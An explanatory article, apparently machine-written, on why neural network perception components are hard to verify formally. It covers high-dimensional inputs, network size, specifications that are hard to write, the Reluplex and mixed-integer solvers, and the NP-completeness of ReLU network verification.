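# Why neural network components are hard to verify formally: high-dimensional inputs, deep networks and perception that resists specification

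## What a formal proof about a system requires

Formal verification means proving or refuting mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every allowed case, including those that testers would not think to try. Engineers use it on microchips and critical software, and researchers have been trying to extend it to systems that contain neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters fitted to data by a computer. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) call this goal "verified AI" in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They trace the difficulty of verifying perception (the part of a system that interprets camera images and other sensor data) to three barriers, each of which blocks something a proof needs: inputs with very many dimensions, networks too large to turn into a model that can be checked, and tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, that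 nobody can define exactly.

### System, environment, specification

A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, starts from three inputs. It needs a model of the system, S. It needs an environment model, E, which describes mathematically everything outside the system that can affect it. And it needs a specification, Φ, the precise mathematical statement of what the system must do. The question is whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ. In the notation that Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, takes over from traditional formal methods, with the letters changed to match, this is

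$$E, S \models \Phi$$

where the symbol ⊨ reads "satisfies".

When a verifier establishes that the system S satisfies the specification Φ, some verifiers also output a proof that a second program can check. When it finds that S does not satisfy Φ, it typically returns a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run that violates Φ. For example, S might be a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to avoid interfering with each other, and Φ might require that they never deadlock. A counterexample is then an order of steps after which two parts wait for each other forever. A programmer can replay those steps and repair the fault.

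Formal verification works routinely for circuits and device drivers (the programs through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware). Wing lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the industrial users. Seshia and colleagues point to conditions that make it possible. The engineers know the system exactly, because it is a C program or a circuit in a hardware description language. The interface to the environment is clear. A driver, for example, interacts with the rest of the computer through a fixed set of calls. The requirement can be written in logic, although good specifications take effort even in these fields.

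### Over-approximation, soundness, completeness

To verify a driver without modeling the whole operating system, engineers usually use an over-approximation, a simpler model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. For the driver, E might be a model that calls the driver's routines in any order, including orders that no real operating system would produce. If the driver behaves correctly with this E, it also behaves correctly with the real operating system. The drawback is that the verifier may raise a false alarm, reporting a failure that depends on an order of calls that never occurs.

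When a verifier raises a false alarm about a device driver, an engineer can rule out the impossible order of events behind it and run the verifier again. But a model of rush-hour traffic that lets every other car do anything at any moment contains a crash for almost any way of driving. Seshia and colleagues expect such models to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

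Two further terms describe how far one can rely on a verifier's answers.

- A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A program that tries a million random inputs, sees no failure and reports "proved" is unsound, since the next input might fail.
- A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that runs a memoryless circuit with 20 input wires on all 1,048,576 combinations is complete (and sound).

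A program that answers "unknown" to every question is also sound, but useless. Real tools fall between these extremes. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods that are all sound, but several give up completeness by using over-approximations for speed. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) finds the same preference for soundness over completeness in tools built for larger networks. This preference is sensible because a false alarm only wastes time, while a missed violation defeats the purpose of the proof.

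### A network as a formula

For the purposes of a proof, a perception network, which turns sensor data into statements about the scene, is a function from a vector of numbers to another vector of numbers. The networks that researchers verify most often are feedforward ReLU networks. ReLU is the function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). With L layers, and in the form that *SART* (2026), a paper on making such proofs cheaper, sets out, the network f computes

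$$a^{(0)} = x$$

$$a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big), \quad \ell = 1, \dots, L-1$$

$$f(x) = W^{(L)} a^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}$$

Each layer multiplies the previous vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and, except in the last layer, replaces every negative entry with zero. In a classifier, the output holds one score per label, and the predicted label is the one with the highest score.

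The verifier can read every weight in the network, so in one sense S is known as exactly as any circuit, but it lacks a structure that a person designed. In Wing's rough description, a deep network is a tangle of if-then-else statements that no programmer would have written, and each ReLU does contribute one "if".

The usual property of such a component has the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q":

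$$\text{for all } x: \quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

P does the work of the environment model and Q that of the specification. A toy network from *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on how to divide verification problems into cases, is small enough to follow by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Let P be the condition that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If Q is the condition that the output stays above −0.5, the property is false. The input (0.3, 0.7) is a counterexample because the first ReLU gives 0.6 and the second gives 0, so the output is −0.6.

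Now let Q be the claim that the output never exceeds 0.5. Q is true because the output is never positive. When x₁ is at most x₂, the second term is zero and the output is −2x₁; otherwise the output is −x₁ − x₂. A quick verifier might bound each ReLU separately, placing the first between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, and so the output between −2 and 1. This is an over-approximation, because an output of 1 would require x₁ to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. The bound proves that the output never exceeds 1 but leaves Q undecided. The verifier is sound but incomplete, and the gap arises entirely because it ignores that both terms depend on x₁.

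The annual competition for these tools uses problems of the same form. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each instance consists of a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools give conflicting answers, they therefore take the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation and settle the conflict by running the network on it once. There is no equally easy way to check a claimed proof.

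Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which defines a standard language for verification problems, that networks normally run in finite-precision arithmetic, while verifiers often treat them as functions on the real numbers. The program on the chip can therefore differ from the proved formula by a rounding error, so even for a bare network, S is only a model of what runs. The difference matters when outputs are close to the boundary of the output condition Q. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the input condition P exactly, but its computed output could fall short of violating Q by up to 0.0001. The tool still received its points in such a case, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a rival that had reported a proof.

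### Local robustness

By far the most studied property of this form is local robustness: the network's answer stays the same for every input within a fixed small distance ε of one given input x₀. If the network gives x₀ the label i, Liu and colleagues would write the property as

$$\|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_i(x) > f_j(x) \text{ for every other label } j$$

The subscript p determines how distance is measured, and two choices are common. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any entry of the vector or, for an image, to any pixel value. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

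Two common measures of how far an image has been altered, the largest change to any one number and the Euclidean distance, can rank the same alterations in opposite orders. A colour photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels is a vector of 1.8 million numbers, each from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to every number brightens the image too faintly for a human eye to notice. The largest change is 1, but the Euclidean distance is about 1,342. Changing a single number by 100 makes both distances 100. A limit of 2 on the largest change therefore allows the faint brightening and excludes the single speck, while a Euclidean limit of 200 does the opposite. Verifiers often use the largest change, partly because it gives each pixel value an upper and a lower limit, which are linear constraints.

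Local robustness is convenient to specify because it only compares the network's answers with each other, so nobody has to define a pedestrian. For the same reason, it guarantees rather little. If the network mistakes the pedestrian in x₀ for a shadow, local robustness around x₀ guarantees the same mistake on every nearby image. The distance ε is also hard to choose. Meng and colleagues observe that a very small ε may not reflect the network's real robustness, and that a very large one includes images so different from the original that a different answer would be reasonable.

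### An emergency brake

The standard example in work on verified AI is an automatic emergency brake, which *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) models in simulation. A camera records the road ahead, and a perception network classifies each image as showing an obstacle or not. A controller uses this classification, the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle to determine whether to brake. Braking changes the car's speed and position, which changes the next camera image, so the system forms what engineers call a closed loop.

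S comprises the camera, the network, the controller and the vehicle with its brakes. E is the rest: the road, the other vehicles, pedestrians, light and weather. For Φ, Dreossi and colleagues require that the distance to the obstacle ahead never falls below a threshold τ, for instance 5 metres:

$$\Phi = G_{[0,T]}\,\big(\mathrm{dist}(t) \ge \tau\big)$$

G means "at every moment", here from time 0 to time T. The formula has no terms for images, labels or a network. It is a system-level specification, a requirement on the whole car.

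One can also ask about the network alone, and then all three inputs change.

| | Question about the network | Question about the car |
|---|---|---|
| S | the perception network | camera, network, controller, vehicle |
| E | the images that P allows | road, traffic, pedestrians, light, weather |
| Φ | Q, for instance "the label stays the same" | the distance never falls below τ |
| Counterexample | one image | a run that brings the car too close |

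The right-hand column requires much more of E. Because of the closed loop, each image depends on what the brake did a moment earlier, so a fixed collection of photographs cannot serve as the environment model. E has to cover what the camera would record from every position the car might reach through braking.

Neither kind of property implies the other. In one simulation by Dreossi and colleagues, radar measured distances up to 30 metres and the camera mattered only beyond that. The car approached a stationary vehicle at 25 miles per hour. When the network missed the vehicle at a starting distance of 40 metres, the cars collided, but at 45 metres the brake still stopped the car in time. A second network misread an image of a vehicle less than 5 metres away, which made no difference because the brake did not rely on the camera at that range. A network's errors can therefore be harmless to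 the car. The simulated car also crashed from some starting speeds and distances even with a perfect classifier in place of the network, so no proof about the network could have prevented those crashes.

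## 2010 to 2022: Early results and the statement of the barriers

### The first proofs

In 2010, engineers used neural networks almost exclusively in systems with the lowest safety requirements, because they had no effective way to show that a network would never produce a dangerous output. Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) describes what they believed was the first attempt to prove this formally.

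Pulina and Tacchella's network predicted the position, in metres, of the end of an industrial robot arm along one axis. It took six joint angles as input and had three hidden neurons and 25 parameters. They trained it on 141 simulated poses in which the end of the arm was within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace, and they wanted to prove that every prediction would stay within that range too. The input condition P lets each joint angle vary over an interval, and the output condition Q requires the prediction to be between −0.35 and 0.35.

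The hidden neurons used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), an S-shaped curve that solvers cannot handle exactly. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over an interval of length p, and a box of width p and height p/4 can contain that piece. Replacing the curve with boxes gives an over-approximation of the network made of linear constraints, which an existing solver can search for a violation. When the solver finds one, the program runs the real network on the same input. If the real network stays within the limit, the violation is a false alarm, and the program divides p by 1.1 and starts again with narrower boxes.

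The program found real violations of the 0.35-metre limit, and even of a 0.55-metre limit. The tightest limit it proved was 0.575 metres, 64 percent wider than the intended 0.35. That proof took about six seconds, but the time depended heavily on the width of the boxes. For a network with three hidden neurons and a looser limit of 0.65 metres, the solver needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

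Ordinary testing had given little warning of these violations. On poses left out of training, the network's typical error was 2.4 centimetres and its largest was 12.3 centimetres, which Pulina and Tacchella say practitioners would find very satisfactory. But for one pose that came up as a false alarm during the search, the network predicted 0.484 metres where the simulator gave 0.17. When Pulina and Tacchella added this pose to the training data with its correct position and retrained the network, they could prove a limit of 0.4 metres. When they added a random pose instead, in ten attempts, they got limits between 0.47 and 0.6 metres.

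The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls this paper the seminal contribution to the field and names scaling to networks of relevant size as the open problem. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) recounts a search of the software verification literature in which this paper was the first relevant one to turn up.

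### Adversarial examples

The networks that classified photographs by 2013 were far larger and performed very well on test images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make such a network f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

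Here m is the number of pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the label l, adjusting the weighting until the label changed. This worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples. An average distortion of about 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, was enough to make AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label assorted photographs as ostriches.

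Experiments on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues show why test accuracy had not revealed adversarial examples. One network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons misclassified only 1.64 percent of test images and none of its training images. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples lie in pockets of very low probability close to almost every image. A tester could therefore try many random variations of an image without finding an adversarial example near it.

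The failures also carried over to networks trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of the digit images. Changes designed for a network trained on one half, when enlarged to size 0.1, caused an error rate of 43 percent in a network of the same design trained on the other half. Random noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7 percent.

The same work includes an early attempt at a guarantee. It computes an upper bound on how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplies these bounds to get one for the whole network. If the product is small, no adversarial example can exist nearby. For AlexNet, the eight bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, even excluding the layers that normalise contrast. A bound that large rules out adversarial examples only for changes far too small to be of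 interest. The method is sound, but its looseness can multiply with every layer because the layers' worst cases may never coincide, so a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

### The argument of 2016 and its revisions

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry published the first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in July 2016 and revised it in 2017, 2020 and 2022. Seshia and colleagues list five challenges in the 2020 version:

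- Environment modelling: nobody can name every variable in the surroundings of a car in city traffic, or say for certain how the people there will behave.
- Formal specification: a proof needs an exact requirement, and for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian nobody has one.
- Modelling learning systems: the system model S has to include a component that is very large, takes in images and may keep changing.
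- Scalable design and verification: the programs that search for proofs or generate test data have to handle discrete decisions, continuous motion and probabilities together.
- Correct-by-construction design: engineers would like to build components that satisfy their specification from the outset, and have few methods for doing so.

The list was different at first. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues counted generating training and test data as a separate challenge, and discussed adversarial examples under it. Their modelling challenge was mainly about systems that keep learning. They added only that a network could be "challenging enough" to model even when it was no longer being trained. The 2017 revision introduced correct-by-construction design but still did not list the dimension of the input separately. In 2020 they divided the modelling challenge into four parts: the input space, the parameter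 space, online adaptation and context.

They also became more cautious in stating the goal. In 2016 they defined verified AI as systems that are "provably correct", and from 2020 as systems with strong, "ideally provable", assurances of correctness. By 2022 there was much work on faster tools for checking robustness and similar properties of networks, but they considered it insufficient as long as the tools analysed a network apart from the system around it.

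### The input space

The 1000 by 600 pixel images that Seshia and colleagues assume for the emergency brake have 1.8 million values with 256 possible levels each, so there are

$$256^{1{,}800{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}334{,}000}$$

possible images, a number with about 4.3 million digits. In operation, the network receives a stream of such images.

This rules out checking the images one by one, but a proof need not do that. Take a linear function of a million inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let each input move by at most ε. The output can then change by at most

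$$\varepsilon \, (|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

and the bound is exact, because pushing every input in the direction of its weight's sign reaches it. A computer adds up a million numbers in an instant, and the question is settled.

The same sum shows that adding inputs widens the gap between the worst case and a random trial. Suppose there are a million inputs, every weight is 0.001 or −0.001, and ε is 0.01. The worst change shifts the output by 10, while changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.01. Local robustness therefore becomes harder to achieve and to test for as the number of inputs grows, though for a linear function it is no harder to decide. This fits the observation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) that many people took adversarial examples for a flaw of deep networks,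 although linear classifiers have the same problem.

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 128 input wires and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, but a verifier can prove it correct by showing that each position handles its two digits and the carry properly. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods can handle circuits with high-dimensional inputs. They see perception as different because its inputs mix discrete and continuous variables, while a circuit's inputs are all zeros and ones.

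High input dimension does make one family of methods impractical, the family that cuts the input space into small boxes and checks each one. Cutting the range of each of the robot arm's six joint angles into ten intervals gives a million boxes, which a computer can check. Cutting the range of each of 1.8 million pixel values in half gives a number of boxes with more than half a million digits.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a compact description of which pixel arrays are real scenes. Pulina and Tacchella could write P in one line because every combination of joint angles within the permitted intervals is a pose of the robot arm. Almost all pixel arrays, by contrast, look like random static that no camera on a road will record. If P admits every array, Q has to prescribe an answer for static, which has no right answer. If P admits only a small neighbourhood of one photograph,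 the proof does not cover streets that nobody has photographed. P should admit exactly the images that this camera could record of a road with a pedestrian on it, but nobody knows a formula for that set.

### How much of the input space a network assigns to each class

Networks do answer on static, often with great confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how far this goes. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as cat, as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample it, they begin with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixel values so as to raise the network's confidence in "cat", stopping once it passes 90 percent. They then estimate over how many dimensions the samples spread. One of their two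 measures is the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k.

They first examined a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 3,072 values per image. The network classified about 95 percent of normal test images correctly, but none under attack. Measured by participation ratio, its perceptual manifolds had about 3,000 dimensions, while the photographs of a class had about 10. The other measure, which uses distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the manifolds and about 20 for the photographs. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values here, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000,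 compared with roughly 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, gave similar figures, and its region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". The samples looked like noise to humans.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this accounts for adversarial examples: a region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image. They make the argument precise in a toy model in which the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D. Its expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

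$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072 and a suitable choice of radii, the squared distance falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d equals D.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which other researchers had trained to resist attacks. They measured resistance as the share of test images whose label a set of strong attacks fails to change when no input value may move by more than 8/255. This is an upper limit on the true share, because a better attack might succeed where these fail. The more resistant networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250. In the few classes where the dimension fell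 lowest, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer. All 18 networks take the same 3,072 inputs, yet their measured resistance ranged from 0 to more than 70 percent, so the number of inputs cannot explain the weakness by itself. Theories that treat adversarial examples as inevitable in high dimensions have to account for that spread.

The comparison with human perception is less secure than it appears from the numbers. Strictly speaking, any region of this kind that contains an image also contains all sufficiently similar images, so it has the full 3,072 dimensions. The study measures how widely its samples spread. It represents human perception with a collection of photographs, although people also recognise cats in drawings and badly distorted pictures. A participation ratio of 10 does not mean that ten numbers describe a cat, because coarse patterns of light and dark account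 for most of the variance in photographs. Outside the toy model, the link between dimension and resistance is a correlation, and training against attacks could produce both. Salvatore and colleagues report that researchers have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

The measurements confirm that a network's own confidence cannot supply the description of real scenes missing from the condition P, because the network is also confident about vast amounts of noise. They also give some reason to hope that real scenes vary in far fewer ways than pixel arrays do. If so, a description in terms of the scene itself would be much shorter than one in terms of pixels.

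### The parameter space

The networks that Seshia and colleagues used for the emergency brake had up to 60 million parameters and tens of layers, while the robot arm's network had 25 parameters and one hidden layer. The parameter count is only a rough guide to the difficulty, because a linear function can have a million parameters and still be checked with a single sum. In a ReLU network, much of the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which can double the number of cases to consider. With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. A verifier can skip most of these, but a 2017 proof showed that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

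Engineers normally verify a large system by leaving out the parts that do not affect the requirement. To prove that a processor never confuses two memory addresses, they might omit the circuit that multiplies numbers. This only works if the parts have known and separate functions, and Szegedy and colleagues found evidence that the neurons of an image network do not. The digit images that most strongly activated a given neuron tended to share a visible feature, such as a round stroke at the bottom, which suggested that the neuron detected that feature. But the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of neurons shared features just as clearly. They inferred that the information lies in the layer as a whole. If that is right, a verifier cannot count on simplifying a network by discarding the neurons irrelevant to pedestrians, because there may be none.

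### Systems that keep learning

Some systems, such as robots that learn by trial and error, keep adjusting their parameters while in use. A proof about such a system may no longer apply after the parameters change. Seshia and colleagues see two options. One is a proof that covers every change learning might bring about, which requires a model of the learning process and of all the data it might encounter. The other is to repeat the verification as the system changes, which requires a verifier fast enough to keep up.

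Pulina and Tacchella found that, in some cases, adding just one pose to the training data and retraining the network left them unable to prove a limit they had proved before. A network whose parameters stay fixed after training avoids this problem until its maker updates it.

### Tasks that are hard to formalise

Even a verifier that could handle 60 million parameters and had a description of all real scenes would still need Q, the condition on the output. For the emergency brake, Q would have to define in terms of pixels when an image shows a pedestrian. The definition would have to determine whether to count a person behind a parked van with only one arm visible, a person on a poster or a child inside a cardboard box. Seshia and colleagues call such a definition "extremely difficult, if not impossible". In 2022 they added that the problem would remain if engineers replaced the network with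 another kind of program, so this barrier, unlike the size of the network, comes from the task.

Machine learning uses labelled data in place of a definition. People mark which photographs contain pedestrians, and training fits the network to their answers. These labels cover only the photographs that someone has marked, whereas a formal specification covers every allowed input. The digit network reproduced every label in its training data but failed on adversarial examples that were almost identical to the training images.

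The lack of a specification for perception also affects the proof about the whole car. Engineers usually verify a large system in parts. They prove that each part meets its own specification when the other parts give it suitable inputs, and then that the specifications together imply the requirement on the whole system. For example, they might prove that the brake controller stops the car in time if the camera's labels are correct. To use that result, they also have to prove that the labels are correct, but nobody can state that condition formally.

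Not every label needs to be correct, since some of the network errors that Dreossi and colleagues simulated were harmless to the car. What the network must get right depends on the radar, the brakes and the car's speed, so specifying it requires modeling them too. Seshia and colleagues therefore proposed starting with a requirement on the whole car and deriving the network's requirements from it.

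## 2017: Exact solvers and the proof that the problem is hard

### On or off

Solvers can handle a ReLU exactly, unlike the logistic function that Pulina and Tacchella had to cover with boxes. A ReLU is off when its input is negative and on when it is positive. Once we choose which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network is linear. The search for a counterexample is then a linear program, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly.

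A small example from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) has two inputs between −2 and 2 and computes

$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

The question is whether y can be −5 or less. Two ReLUs give four on/off patterns:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −(x₁ + x₂) | −4 |
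| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | −4 |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

y doesn't reach −5 in any pattern, which proves that it always stays above −5. The same method is sound and complete for any ReLU network. The amount of computation grows with the number of patterns, which can reach 2ⁿ when n ReLUs are undecided, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative within the allowed region.

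### Reluplex

The simplex method is a standard algorithm for linear programs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends it to ReLUs, putting off the choice between on and off for as long as possible.

The simplex method looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep each variable between a lower and an upper bound. It starts by giving every variable a value. If a value is out of bounds, the method moves it back and adjusts other variables until the equations hold again. This may push another variable out of bounds, which the method repairs next. It stops when every value is within its bounds, or when one is out of bounds and no other variable can move within its own bounds to help fix it. In the second case, the linear program has no solution.

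Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input s and its output z, and allows z = ReLU(s) to be temporarily false. It then works as follows:

1. Repair any variable that is out of bounds, as in the simplex method.
2. If all variables are within bounds but some pair violates z = ReLU(s), change s or z so that the pair agrees, and return to step 1.
3. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case with s ≤ 0 and a case with s ≥ 0, and search each.
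4. Report a counterexample if all conditions hold at once. Report a proof if every case turns out to be impossible.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The two ReLUs have inputs s₁ = x and s₂ = −x and outputs z₁ and z₂. All values start at zero.

| Step | x | s₁ | z₁ | s₂ | z₂ | y | Still wrong |
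|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ z₁ + z₂ |
| Raise z₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₁ ≠ ReLU(s₁) |
| Raise s₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower s₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex finds the answer, x = 0.5, without splitting on either ReLU.

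Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. During the search, Reluplex uses the equations to tighten the bounds on each variable. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, that ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs left none of the others to split. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the splits that caused it. If it is eight splits deep and finds a contradiction that already held after the fifth, it abandons the sixth, seventh and eighth in one step.

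Katz and colleagues prove that these rules are sound and complete. Their program uses rounded arithmetic for speed, so it is not quite sound. After every 5,000 of its main algebraic steps, it measures the accumulated rounding error and recomputes its equations from the original ones if the error exceeds one millionth. They say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them.

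### The mixed-integer encoding

Another exact method gives the solver a switch for each ReLU. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the ReLU's input s is known to lie between l and u, one adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and requires

$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge s, \quad z \le u\,\delta, \quad z \le s - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

With δ = 0 these inequalities force z to be 0, and with δ = 1 they force it to equal s. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that they describe the ReLU exactly, provided the bounds are valid. The solver typically begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, so its speed depends on how tight the bounds are. If l is −1 and u is 1, then δ = 0.5 allows an input of 0 to produce an output as high as 0.5. With bounds of −1000 and 1000, that output can reach 500. *When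 Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that such loose approximations often make the solver slow. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) attributes the version with separate bounds l and u to Tjeng and Tedrake. Lomuscio and Maganti, and also Cheng and colleagues, used the larger of −l and u as the size of both bounds, which is equally exact but gives a somewhat looser approximation.

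Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, on eight simple questions about aircraft networks, each of which had a solution. Reluplex found all eight solutions, taking 2 to 93 seconds for each. Gurobi found three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on each of the other five. According to its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid splitting cases and timed out whenever it could not. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two answered two questions each and two answered none. The comparison probably understates what mixed-integer solvers can do, because Katz and colleagues encoded every ReLU with the same very large constant instead of bounds specific to each one.

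### Why the problem is NP-complete

Reluplex can still need exponentially many splits, and Katz and colleagues give a reason to expect this of any exact method. They prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete problem is among the hardest in this class, because a fast algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

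The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with three clauses and four variables, here renamed a to d:

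$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot b \lor c \lor d)$$

To turn the formula into a network, let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$$

This is 0 if all three inputs are 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is exactly 1. For a negated variable such as ¬a, the network uses 1 − a. It then adds the results for all clauses. With b and c true, the sum is 3, so the formula is satisfied. With only b true, the last clause fails and the sum is 2. In general, a formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes the sum equal to m.

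The remaining difficulty is that a network also accepts fractions. The input condition P is a list of linear inequalities, which can keep an input between 0 and 1 but cannot limit it to those two values. If fractions were allowed, the construction would fail, because setting every input to 1/2 would make each clause add up to 3/2, which is more than 1, and so every clause in every formula would count as true.

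Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions with an extra part of the network that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x, where ε is a small number. They required the result to be between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that this does not work, because every x from 0 to 1 meets the requirement, including 1/2. Their replacement is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

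which equals the distance from x to 1/2, minus 1/2. It is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes every fraction.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the theorem, the claim that a computer can check a solution quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they did not prove that, when counterexamples exist, at least one has few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and off, then solve the linear program that remains. A standard result about linear programs shows that some counterexample is short enough. The same argument gives a fast algorithm for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs, however many inputs and weights they have. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that a network with no ReLUs leaves only one linear program to solve.

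So nobody knows an exact method that is fast on every ReLU network. Such a method would also give fast solutions to 3-SAT and thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one in decades of trying. The theorem's hard cases are networks built to represent difficult formulas. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such networks, so the theorem does not imply that the networks people train are hard to verify.

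### Small, noisy and repeated networks

The problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) under most of the obvious restrictions on the network's shape. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also prove it for networks whose weights and biases all come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves it for networks with a single input and a single output.

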